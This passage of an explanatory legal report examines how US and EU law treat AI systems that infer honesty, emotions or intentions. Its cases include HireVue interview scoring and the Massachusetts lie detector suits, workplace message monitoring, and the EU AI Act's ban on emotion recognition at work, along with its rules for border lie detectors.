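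However, a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, arrange another appointment or seek admission to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's words, and their options are mostly to ban the user, refer the case or do nothing. Therapists also assess people who have come to them for treatment, whereas a chatbot company searches through a huge number of users, most of them harmless. A court can compare a therapist's decision with what other competent therapists would have done, but chatbot reviewers have no established profession to provide such a standard.

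Even a therapist might have had no duty to warn anyone in the Tumbler Ridge case. In 1980 the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a threat against an unspecified child in a neighbourhood, and a 1985 state law limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar's chats named nobody, they would probably not meet that standard.

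Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view of danger in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist wanted to reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure when there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. It also held that a threat can be urgent without a particular date, which would have fit the Tumbler Ridge case better than a narrow reading of "imminent". The ruling allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan but did not create a general duty to disclose.

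A duty to warn may also discourage the conversations it depends on. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states is not conclusive, and people might confide in a chatbot even when they know the company can report them.

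## US employers: scored interviews and monitored messages

Job applicants may not know what an employer is judging their answers for. In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with CVS, the American pharmacy chain. CVS had him answer questions on video using software from HireVue, a company that records job interviews and scores them automatically. He did not get the job, and in 2023 he sued CVS, alleging that it had given him an unlawful lie detector test.

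Massachusetts, where Baker lives, forbids employers to give lie detector tests to applicants or staff. Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) quotes the law's definition, which covers a polygraph or "any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or assess a person's honesty. The definition includes tests that only purport to help with this, so an employer cannot escape the law by showing that its detector doesn't work. Every job application in the state must carry a notice of the ban.

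### Baker v. CVS Health

Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists questions that HireVue's customers could ask, such as "What does integrity mean to you?" His lawyers alleged that HireVue sent the interview videos to Affectiva, whose software labels facial movements and infers emotions such as anger, contempt and joy. They alleged that HireVue then combined signals such as intonation and eye contact into an "employability" score.

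The lawyers quoted HireVue's marketing to show that this was lie detection. It said video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". HireVue had also described conscientious employees as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor", and one of its patents listed honesty among the qualities an interview might assess. These statements are good evidence that HireVue was willing to advertise lie detection, but weak evidence that CVS wanted it.

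CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). It argued that the omission had not harmed Baker and that the law did not let individuals sue over it. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants* quotes her reasoning that the notice would have "primed him to view the interview more critically", so its absence could plausibly have led him to take part.

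Her ruling let the case continue but did not establish that the interview was a lie detector. Baker and CVS reported a tentative settlement on 17 July 2024, according to Law360, so the question never went to trial.

### From faces to transcripts

The allegations about Baker's face may have been out of date by the time he applied. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020, though the company said only that it had removed this from new assessments. It announced the change in January 2021, a year after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue (2021) said it made the change because language analysis had improved so much that faces no longer added much to its predictions. EPIC (2021) noted that the company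 also acknowledged the public outcry.

Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still analysed intonation at that point. HireVue has since dropped that too, and according to its *2025 Explainability Statement*, the software that scores video interviews uses only the applicant's words.

The software transcribes the answers. A language model then converts the text into numbers, and a regression turns those into a score for a particular competency. HireVue has 19 such models, for competencies including communication, dependability and willingness to learn. It trained them on answers that human experts had rated, so the software predicts how an expert would rate an answer.

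Across 99,411 answers, the software's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' ratings. That is substantial agreement, but it doesn't show that the software or the experts can identify a dependable employee. If the experts' ratings correlated at 0.5 with actual dependability, and the software detected nothing about dependability that the experts missed, its scores would correlate with dependability at only about 0.35 (0.69 × 0.5).

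HireVue says that accents do not affect scoring because the software works from text. That text comes from a transcription program, which gets fewer than one in ten English words wrong on average. If the program makes more mistakes with some accents, the software will score applicants with those accents on words they did not say.

HireVue's best argument is that every applicant gets the same questions and the same scoring. The company also penalises score differences between demographic groups when it trains its models, and then applies the "four-fifths rule", under which regulators may suspect discrimination if one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. If 50 per cent of men pass, for example, at least 40 per cent of women should. This limits unequal treatment of groups, but a tool could meet the standard and still misjudge many individuals in every group.

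Applicants can opt out of automated scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers against the same criteria. HireVue stresses that employers make the final decision. But employers also set the pass mark, and an employer with thousands of applicants may never watch the interviews that score below it.

### How an employer's purpose decides the case

Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* reports that Baker's lawsuit was one of the first of dozens. In October 2025 Judge Brian Murphy dismissed a lie detector claim against the bank JPMorgan, which had also used HireVue. His reasoning, reproduced in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), was that almost anything can be a lie detector if an employer uses it as one, even an IQ test given in the belief that people with certain scores are deceitful. But the applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had shown only that a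 HireVue interview could serve this purpose, not that JPMorgan had used it that way.

Saint Cyr's appeal may fail too. The judges seemed doubtful of his claim at a July 2026 hearing, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). They had apparently not ruled by early December.

A claim against Amazon has gone further, although it involves no video. Amazon's Workstyle Assessment asks applicants to rate statements about traits such as planning and persistence. Amazon allegedly told them that it also looked for suspicious behaviour, including fabricated answers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that Judge William Young allowed the case to continue in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed a similar claim against AT&T. The applicant in that case had based the claim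 on an instruction to answer honestly, according to Manganis's *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (2026).

Some test of purpose is necessary, because every interviewer forms an impression of whether applicants are being honest. But such a test puts applicants at a disadvantage, because they seldom know what an employer does with their scores and usually cannot demand its records until their claim has survived a motion to dismiss. Employers can also benefit from describing their tests carefully. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?* advises them not to describe personality tests as detecting dishonesty. Some employers may respond by no longer using machines to judge honesty, but others may only rename the score.

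Suing over the missing notice alone has also become harder. Murphy sent that part of Saint Cyr's case to state court because Saint Cyr had no standing in federal court. A state judge then dismissed several other notice claims because the employers had used no lie detectors and the missing notice had made no difference to the applicants' lives, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

### The federal ban

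The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone who refuses to take one. The U.S. Code's *§ 2001. Definitions* defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or a "similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" used to give an opinion on someone's honesty.

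Federal, state and local governments are exempt as employers, so the Pentagon can plan its own lie detector. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may give polygraph tests to certain applicants and staff. Other private employers may test employees they reasonably suspect of involvement in a theft or similar loss. These exceptions for private employers cover only polygraphs, so a security firm may not replace an applicant's polygraph test with a camera-based lie detector.

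The Department of Labor's regulations, published in the eCFR, always classify voice stress analysis as a lie detector, even if nobody gives an opinion on honesty. They exclude written or oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". They also bar employers from pretending to use a polygraph to get a confession, the method that worked on students in the 1978 experiment.

Applied to current software, the two laws probably work like this:

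| Tool | Federal act | Massachusetts law |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty score from face or eye movements | Probably applies | Applies |
| Honesty score from a transcript | Unclear | Applies |
| Voice stress analysis | Applies | Applies if used to judge honesty |
| Written honesty questionnaire | Does not apply | Applies |
| Interview scored only for communication or teamwork | Does not apply | Does not apply |

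Federal law is least clear about programs that analyze transcripts. A computer is an electrical device, and a program that labels answers deceptive gives an opinion on honesty, so the act could apply. But the devices the act names measure the body or the voice, so a court might decide that a program reading words is not "similar". An employer could also argue that an automated interview is just an oral honesty test scored by machine. If courts agreed, the act would not cover the text-based methods that have performed best in recent experiments.

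The act applies only to conduct in the United States. Oravec notes that Experian, a credit-rating company, used EyeDetect in Colombia to check that staff were not altering records to get loans for relatives. An American employer could not normally do this in the United States. Even if a Miami office only prepared the paperwork for a test abroad, the act would cover that work.

### Reading staff messages

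Software that reads employees' messages for mood, loyalty or plans to resign generally falls outside both lie detector laws, because it does not assess honesty. The simplest tools search for words. A search for "union" finds people organising a union, but also anyone who mentions a credit union. More advanced tools use a language model to score each message as positive or negative, then look for changes from a person's or team's usual tone. Some also map who writes to whom, and can detect when people who rarely talked begin exchanging many messages.

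CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, a company that analyses messages on workplace platforms such as Slack and Teams. Aware said that its sentiment tool reported on groups and could not identify individuals, but that a separate tool could identify them in cases such as extreme threats.

Employers have also tried to predict union activity and resignations without reading messages. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the supermarket chain owned by Amazon, rated its stores' risk of unionising from figures such as the distance to the nearest union office. In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company's software could predict with 95 per cent accuracy which employees would leave. Outsiders cannot judge that figure without knowing how many employees normally leave, because if 5 per cent do, predicting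 that everyone will stay is also 95 per cent accurate.

Employers have good reasons to examine some messages. They can be liable for harassment that they knew or should have known about, and staff with access to money or secrets can do great damage. But many of these problems are visible in the messages themselves. An abusive message to a colleague is already misconduct, so an employer can act on it without inferring what its author privately feels. Searching everyone's messages for disloyalty or an intention to leave is much harder to justify on these grounds. Oravec argues that personnel managers who have the choice should stop using technological lie detection and build trust in other ways.

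### The reports from the Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other communications. The aim was supposedly to find language hostile to Donald Trump or Musk. One manager reportedly warned, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

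The agency acknowledged looking at AI to improve efficiency, but denied using it in the personnel decisions it was making with DOGE. It neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that AI was monitoring its staff. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to Reuters.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not confirm that the monitoring was happening. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) overstated what Reuters had established by summarising the report as saying that the technology was already in use at the EPA. EPIC (2025) later requested records from the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where The Guardian had reported similar monitoring.

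The reported warning could have silenced people even if no such software existed. If the software did exist, its correct results might have done more harm than its mistakes. A spy detector flags mostly innocent people because spies are rare, but dislike of a president is common, so a program that flagged it could often be right. Its users would then have a list of critics whose views are lawful.

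Government employees have some constitutional protection against such lists. Officials generally may not punish them for their political allegiance, except in posts such as policymaking where loyalty is a legitimate requirement. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the Supreme Court extended this protection to mistaken inferences. A New Jersey police department had demoted Jeffrey Heffernan, a detective, after colleagues saw him holding a campaign sign for the mayor's opponent. He was collecting it for his mother. The court held that he could sue because the department had punished him for the allegiance it attributed to him, even though it was mistaken.

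### A detector trained on scripted insiders

*Insider Threats and Countermeasures Based on AI Lie Detection* (2025), by Kalodanis, Rizomiliotis and colleagues, describes a system meant to help security teams find employees who steal data or help outsiders. One part estimates deception and sentiment from emails and chats. Another analyses which employees communicate with whom and which computer systems they use. The design can also include bodily signals such as heart rate. A final stage combines these into a deception score for each session of computer use and sends alerts to security analysts or personnel staff.

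The researchers tested the new system on 10,000 invented sessions, in which scripts determined which employees were deceptive, and on more than 25,000 real sessions from a university. It was 94.8 per cent accurate, compared with 78.2 per cent for a system of keywords and fixed rules. Kalodanis and colleagues do not give separate results for the two datasets, so the invented sessions may account for much of the success.

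Researchers can use scripted data to test whether the software runs, whether it can find a planted pattern, and whether one design finds it better than another, but not whether real insiders behave like the scripted ones. If the scriptwriters made deceptive employees sound tense or send sudden bursts of messages, the system could score well by learning to detect those signs, even if real insiders don't show them.

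The university data are more realistic, but their labels are weak. Automated rules first flagged suspicious sessions, and security professionals then confirmed or dismissed them. An insider whom the rules missed would probably be labeled innocent, so the system would be marked wrong for detecting that person. The labels also record suspicious conduct rather than lies, and people can do either without the other.

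The published results also suggest that deception was unrealistically common in the tests. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that were deceptive, was 92.3 per cent, and recall, the share of deceptive sessions flagged, was 94.0 per cent. If *p* is the share of sessions that were deceptive, then

1 − accuracy = *p* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)]

which gives 0.052 ≈ *p* × 0.138, so *p* is about 38 per cent. The figures for the two comparison systems imply 44 and 46 per cent, although all three systems should have faced the same sessions. The published numbers may therefore be averages of separate results, but all of them point to a test in which deception was common.

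If the 38 per cent estimate is right, the system wrongly flagged about 4.7 per cent of innocent sessions. If only 10 of 10,000 sessions in a real company were deceptive, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 470. Analysts could check these roughly 480 alerts, but they would read many innocent people's private messages. Kalodanis and colleagues found that the system missed noticeably more deception when they removed the part that estimated sentiment. A system that depends on mood may tend to flag people who are grieving or angry with their manager.

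### What employers may do in 2026

US employers may generally read messages on systems they run, especially if staff have agreed to it. New York requires them to tell new employees in writing about electronic monitoring. But the National Labor Relations Act forbids most private employers from spying on union organising or giving the impression that they are. It also protects employees who discuss pay or working conditions with each other, even if they have no union. An employer may search messages for harassment, but using the same software to find organisers would probably be illegal.

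In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the ban on spying remains.

Private-sector employees have less protection for their politics than government employees, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Some states, including California, limit employers' power to punish political activity. But no general federal law stops a private employer from firing someone over an opinion, whether the person stated it or software inferred it.

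Newer state and city laws mostly address hiring. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent. Since January 2026, it has also prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias, publish the results, and notify applicants in advance. California's civil rights rules apply the state's discrimination law to such tools.

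States may also go further than the federal polygraph act. In 2025 a California appeals court upheld a wrongful discharge claim under the state's own polygraph law, according to Ogletree Deakins' *California Court Of Appeal Upholds Wrongful Discharge Claim Over Polygraph Testing* (2025).

The hiring laws mainly target secrecy and unequal treatment, and do not generally prohibit inferring an applicant's hidden beliefs, honesty or intentions. In most states, an employer who discloses the software and has similar pass rates across groups may still reject applicants because the software scored them as undependable.

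## The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, for using software to infer how people felt during customer service calls. The bank recorded every call, and each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customer's emotional state, according to the regulator's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff used the list to choose whom to call back. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the software also measured silences, interruptions and the speed, volume and tone of speech.

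The bank admitted that it had not told customers about this, saying that an explanation would have made the start of each call too long. Customers also had no way to object. The bank's own assessment had found a high risk to people's rights, but the safeguards it listed were not put into practice.

CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its call handlers' work. The regulator held that the bank should have considered these employees' interests separately because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

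The regulator also found that the software predicted emotions poorly, and thought that such analysis could be justified only in rare situations, such as some medical treatment (DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022)). It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions. It did not rule out all AI analysis of calls but, according to CMS, hinted that only informed, freely given consent could justify something similar. A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

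The decision rested on the GDPR, which required the bank to weigh its own interests against those of the people it analysed. Poor accuracy counted against the bank, so a company with better software might have had a stronger case. The EU's AI Act has since banned most emotion recognition of employees at work, however accurate the software is.

### The four conditions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. It also covers schools and universities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the act did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Data protection authorities and campaigners wanted a general ban on emotion recognition, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that included workplaces.

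Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban in the act's preamble. They doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, a problem psychologists have also raised about reading faces. They also pointed to the imbalance of power at work and in education. Better technology could weaken the first reason but not the second. An employee may suffer more if her manager correctly learns that she is miserable than if the manager is misinformed.

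Article 5(1)(f) applies only if four conditions are met. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The ban applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses a workplace emotion recognition system, so it covers software companies as well as employers. It is less clear whether the ban applies when emotion recognition is only a secondary function, for example in a program that mainly transcribes meetings. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that a seller is covered if its technology is capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, that could include any general-purpose chatbot that can describe the mood of someone in a photograph, so regulators will probably need a narrower test.

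The ban applies to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile does not, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Software may also detect that a pilot is tired, because fatigue and pain are treated as physical states rather than emotions. Calling anger an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has warned that a company could describe its product as detecting expressions when it infers feelings.

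Biometric data includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats, eye movements and typing rhythm, so an employer may not, for example, infer stress from how someone types. The GDPR has a narrower definition, under which data is biometric only if it can identify a person. The European Commission applies the AI Act's own definition, which does not contain this requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, according to the act's preamble, the two definitions should be read together. If a court agreed, a camera that reads moods but cannot identify people could fall outside the ban.

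**The person is at work or in education.** This includes employees, contractors, trainees and volunteers, even if they work from home or in a car. The European Commission also includes job applicants, because employers have power over them too and the intrusion may begin during recruitment. The ban does not cover customers. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers are happy, but the ban does not prevent it from looking for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track staff. Because robbers are rare, nearly everyone such a camera flagged would probably be innocent.

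The ban exempts systems with a medical or safety purpose, but the European Commission reads this exception narrowly. Medical use means an approved medical device, or an aid such as software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. It does not include checking staff for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot justify emotion recognition as a way to prevent theft or fraud. An employer may measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals if stress creates a specific danger, but may not use the readings to judge that person's performance. The employer must also consider whether something less intrusive would work.

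These limits would stop a private company in the EU from using some of the technology in other cases. The insider-threat system designed by Kalodanis and colleagues could include bodily signals such as heart rate. An employer who used these signals to infer emotions could not claim the safety exception, because the system is meant to stop people stealing data. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security, so a European defence ministry could build its own version of the Pentagon's polygraph.

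The article has no exception for consent. This protects employees who would feel unable to refuse, but it also prevents an employer from offering a stress monitor to staff who want one. The European Commission still allows some voluntary use. For example, a call centre employee may use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the personnel department and do not affect the employee's job.

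### Why written text is outside the ban

Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(f) does not cover emotions inferred from written text. It prohibits an employer from estimating an employee's anger from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words she types.

One argument for this distinction is that people can choose their words and leave out what they do not want to reveal, but have little control over their pulse or tone of voice. Employers also have legitimate reasons to analyse text, such as finding harassment. A ban on judging the mood of any text could also affect programs that check whether a press release sounds too harsh.

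Written words may reveal more about feelings than the signals the ban covers. In the 2026 podcast study, models that worked from transcripts came closer to the speakers' own ratings than the speech model did. Neither result was good, and the comparison is rough because the two results concern different aspects of emotion. Still, it suggests that the law has banned one of the weaker methods and left a stronger one available.

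Employers can also switch to scoring only words, as HireVue, the interview company in the CVS case, has already done. The guidelines discuss written text, not transcribed speech, but if a transcript counts as text, an employer in the EU could infer an applicant's enthusiasm from it without breaking the ban.

The GDPR still limits what employers may infer from messages, and member states and collective agreements can give employees more protection than the AI Act does.

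### Does the ban cover intentions?

An employer might try to infer from an employee's face in video meetings whether she is about to resign. It is unclear whether the ban covers this, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only systems that "infer emotions", but Article 3(39) of the act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data.

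In its guidelines, the European Commission concludes that the ban covers systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" (paragraph 245) and that both terms should have a wide meaning (paragraph 247). The Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions, and Wolters Kluwer considers this consistent with the purpose of the ban. A manager who believes that an employee is about to leave can withhold a promotion just as easily as one who believes that the employee is unhappy.

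The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban probably doesn't cover intentions, though it calls the question unclear. Lawmakers used "emotions or intentions" in the definition but only "emotions" in the ban, and courts often assume that different words have different meanings. The Forum also points out that an emotion is a reaction to a situation, while an intention concerns what someone will do next. Another possible argument for this reading is that a company facing a large fine should be able to tell from the text what is illegal.

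The Commission's better argument for including intentions in the ban is that the ban should have the same scope as the act's other rules on emotion recognition, which do cover intentions. Its other argument is that inferring normally involves identifying, so the ban must cover both. That explains why the ban applies to systems that identify emotions as well as those that infer them, but not why it should also apply to intentions.

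The argument from consistency also limits the ban, because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data either. The Commission takes that restriction from the same definition as the word "intentions". Someone who insists on the exact wording in order to leave intentions out should, to be consistent, also drop the restriction to biometric data. The ban would then cover emotions inferred from chat messages:

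| Reading of the ban | Anger inferred from a voice | Plan to resign inferred from a face | Anger inferred from chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the article | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| European Commission | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Banned | Probably not banned | Not banned |

The dispute affects fewer systems than it might seem, because many of them first infer an emotion and then use it to infer an intention. One of the Commission's examples is software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent. The ban would cover that software on any reading, since fury is an emotion. Systems that make predictions directly from bodily signals are harder to classify. Silent Talker, the lie detector in the EU's iBorderCtrl project, turned facial movements into a deception score without naming any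 emotion. An employer that used such a program on its staff could argue that the ban does not apply because lying is not an emotion. The Commission's broad reading weakens that argument, but it does not bind the courts.

### Predicting crime and political opinions

Two other bans in Article 5 deal with hidden states. One covers software that predicts, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum connects this ban with the principle that people should be judged on what they have done. The police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

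The word "solely" makes this ban narrow. A program that rated people's risk of violence from their age, address and personality would be illegal, but adding one relevant fact, such as a recent threat, could take it outside the ban. How much that fact must affect the score therefore matters, because a developer could otherwise include it as a formality.

The other ban covers software that uses biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, religious or philosophical belief, trade union membership, race, sex life or sexual orientation. It also applies outside workplaces, so a shop may not use a camera to guess its customers' politics. Like the ban on emotion recognition, it does not cover text, so it would not apply to the language models that inferred Americans' party from their posts. EU law restricts such inferences mainly through the GDPR.

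### Lie detectors for police and border guards

The AI Act does not ban polygraph-like tools for police and border authorities but classes them as high-risk, along with emotion recognition outside work and education. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the list of high-risk police uses applies only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, and the same qualification applies to border authorities. Police and border forces therefore still need another law that allows them to use a lie detector. The iBorderCtrl consortium seems to have recognised this when it wrote that legal reforms might be necessary.

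The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An airport system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator" is high-risk. So is one that analyses a visa applicant's voice for signs of untruthfulness. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview is not high-risk. Nor is a program that highlights differences between two statements by an asylum seeker, unless it labels those differences as doubts about credibility.

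Software that infers a named traveller's intentions from their recent online searches, to estimate the likelihood of irregular migration, is high-risk but generally legal. The traveller may have searched for asylum rules out of curiosity or for a relative, and may never learn that the searches led to extra questions at the border.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the reasons for the workplace ban. Lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work partly because employers have power over employees, but a border guard has at least as much power over a person seeking asylum. The scientific doubts apply equally at work and at the border. The EU's data protection authorities had called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a ban with only a few exceptions, such as for health and research.

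The best defence of banning emotion recognition at work but not at borders is that a state has to decide whom to admit, often with little evidence besides what the person says, while an employer can usually check references or watch how someone works. But this only justifies using a lie detector if it improves the decision, and iBorderCtrl published no error rates from the border.

The developer of a high-risk system must assess its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties mainly reduce wrong inferences and do much less to protect people whose feelings or intentions the system infers correctly. Human oversight may also be weaker than it sounds. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who had asked for the machine's verdict usually followed it when it was "lie".

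Developers must also register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but police and border systems go into a section that the public cannot see. Anyone who wanted the error rates of a police or border lie detector would still have to request them and might have to sue, as Patrick Breyer did for the iBorderCtrl documents.

### The postponed duties

None of the duties for these high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and is separate from the proposed changes to data protection law, which are still under negotiation. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check systems. The Commission had proposed that the duties start after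 a decision that the standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

A private company using a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 has to meet the duties only if someone significantly changes the system's design. According to Cuatrecasas, one lawful sale before the deadline lets the maker keep selling the same model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A border force that started using a lie detector in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the duties applied to it.

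The delay gives companies and regulators time to agree on how to measure accuracy, which is hard for hidden states because the true state is often unknown. But it also rewards companies that sell a system early and then leave it unchanged, even if a new design would be more accurate.

The postponement does not affect the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has applied throughout. The act's transparency duties also kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. One of these duties requires organisations to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them, except in some uses against crime. Budapest Bank failed to give its callers this information. A company with older software might argue that it is exempt from the duty, because the rule for existing high-risk systems refers to the whole act apart from its bans.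 The GDPR would still require the company to inform its customers.

### Stronger protection for platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps are due to receive broader protection. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from a face, a voice or a written message.

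Article 7 of the directive also forbids platforms to use these systems to:

- process data about workers' private conversations, including those with each other and with their representatives;
- collect data about workers when they are not working or offering to work;
- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action;
- infer political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, disability and several other traits.

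These rules apply even to correct inferences, so a platform that analyses couriers' messages to predict a strike breaks the law whether or not the prediction is right. The rules also cover self-employed workers, who often have fewer rights than employees.

The list still does not mention plans to quit or honesty, so a platform could perhaps use software to judge whether a courier was lying about a lost parcel, as long as it did not process data on the courier's emotional or psychological state. The rule on predicting union activity covers only personal data, so it might not stop a company from rating whole districts by figures such as the distance to the nearest union office, as Whole Foods reportedly did with its stores.

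The Platform Work Directive's protection applies to few workers. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, explain that a business counts as a platform only if it arranges services at least partly online at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. This can include businesses that do not think of themselves as platforms, but it would not normally include the employer of an office worker who reads her chat messages. Germany said in May 2026 that it did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

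Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Parekh and Bell found that many were running late as the date approached and that several had not published draft bills. Germany was still drafting its law in May, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had not taken any steps. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform until it is written into national law, but may be able to claim damages from a state that missed the deadline.

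The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about their algorithms, but some workers may have no representatives. In January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an establishment that can have its own works council.

### Sorting six systems

To classify a system under the AI Act, one has to ask what it infers, from what data, about whom and for what purpose. The following table applies the Commission's reading of the ban:

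| System | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A webcam scores job applicants' enthusiasm from their faces | Banned | Enthusiasm is an emotion, facial movements are biometric data, and the workplace ban covers applicants |
| Software estimates office workers' stress from their typing rhythm | Banned | Typing rhythm is biometric data, and general stress monitoring has no medical or safety purpose |
| A language model scores each employee's mood from chat messages and reports it to managers | High-risk | Text is not biometric data, but the system monitors individual employees' behaviour |
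| A call centre measures anger in customers' voices | High-risk | This is emotion recognition, but customers are not at work |
| A border guard receives a credibility score based on a traveller's face and voice | High-risk | It is a polygraph-like tool for a border authority |
| A headband detects that a lorry driver is falling asleep and sounds an alarm | Outside these rules | Fatigue is a physical state, and the headband only warns the driver |

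Small changes can put a system in a different class. If the interview software scored only the transcript, it would be high-risk as a recruitment tool instead of banned. If the headband measured whether the driver was bored, it would infer an emotion and would need a genuine safety reason. The chat analysis could fall outside the high-risk class if it reported only on the mood of large teams and nobody used it to evaluate individuals. Once the Platform Work Directive was part of national law, a delivery platform could not use the analysis to score couriers' moods.

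Call centres are the most complicated case because every call has two speakers. An employer breaks the ban if its software infers the call handlers' emotions as well as the customers'. A court would probably now find that Budapest Bank's analysis of its employees' voices broke the ban, if it inferred their emotions. If an employer analyses only the customers and gives poor ratings to the handlers whose callers sound angriest, the ban probably does not apply, because the software infers nothing about the handlers' feelings. The system would still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring performance. Even if the software measured anger perfectly, handlers who deal with complaints would get worse ratings than those who sell holidays.

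In May 2026 the European Commission asked for comments on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which may clarify the boundaries of the high-risk class.

### Enforcement

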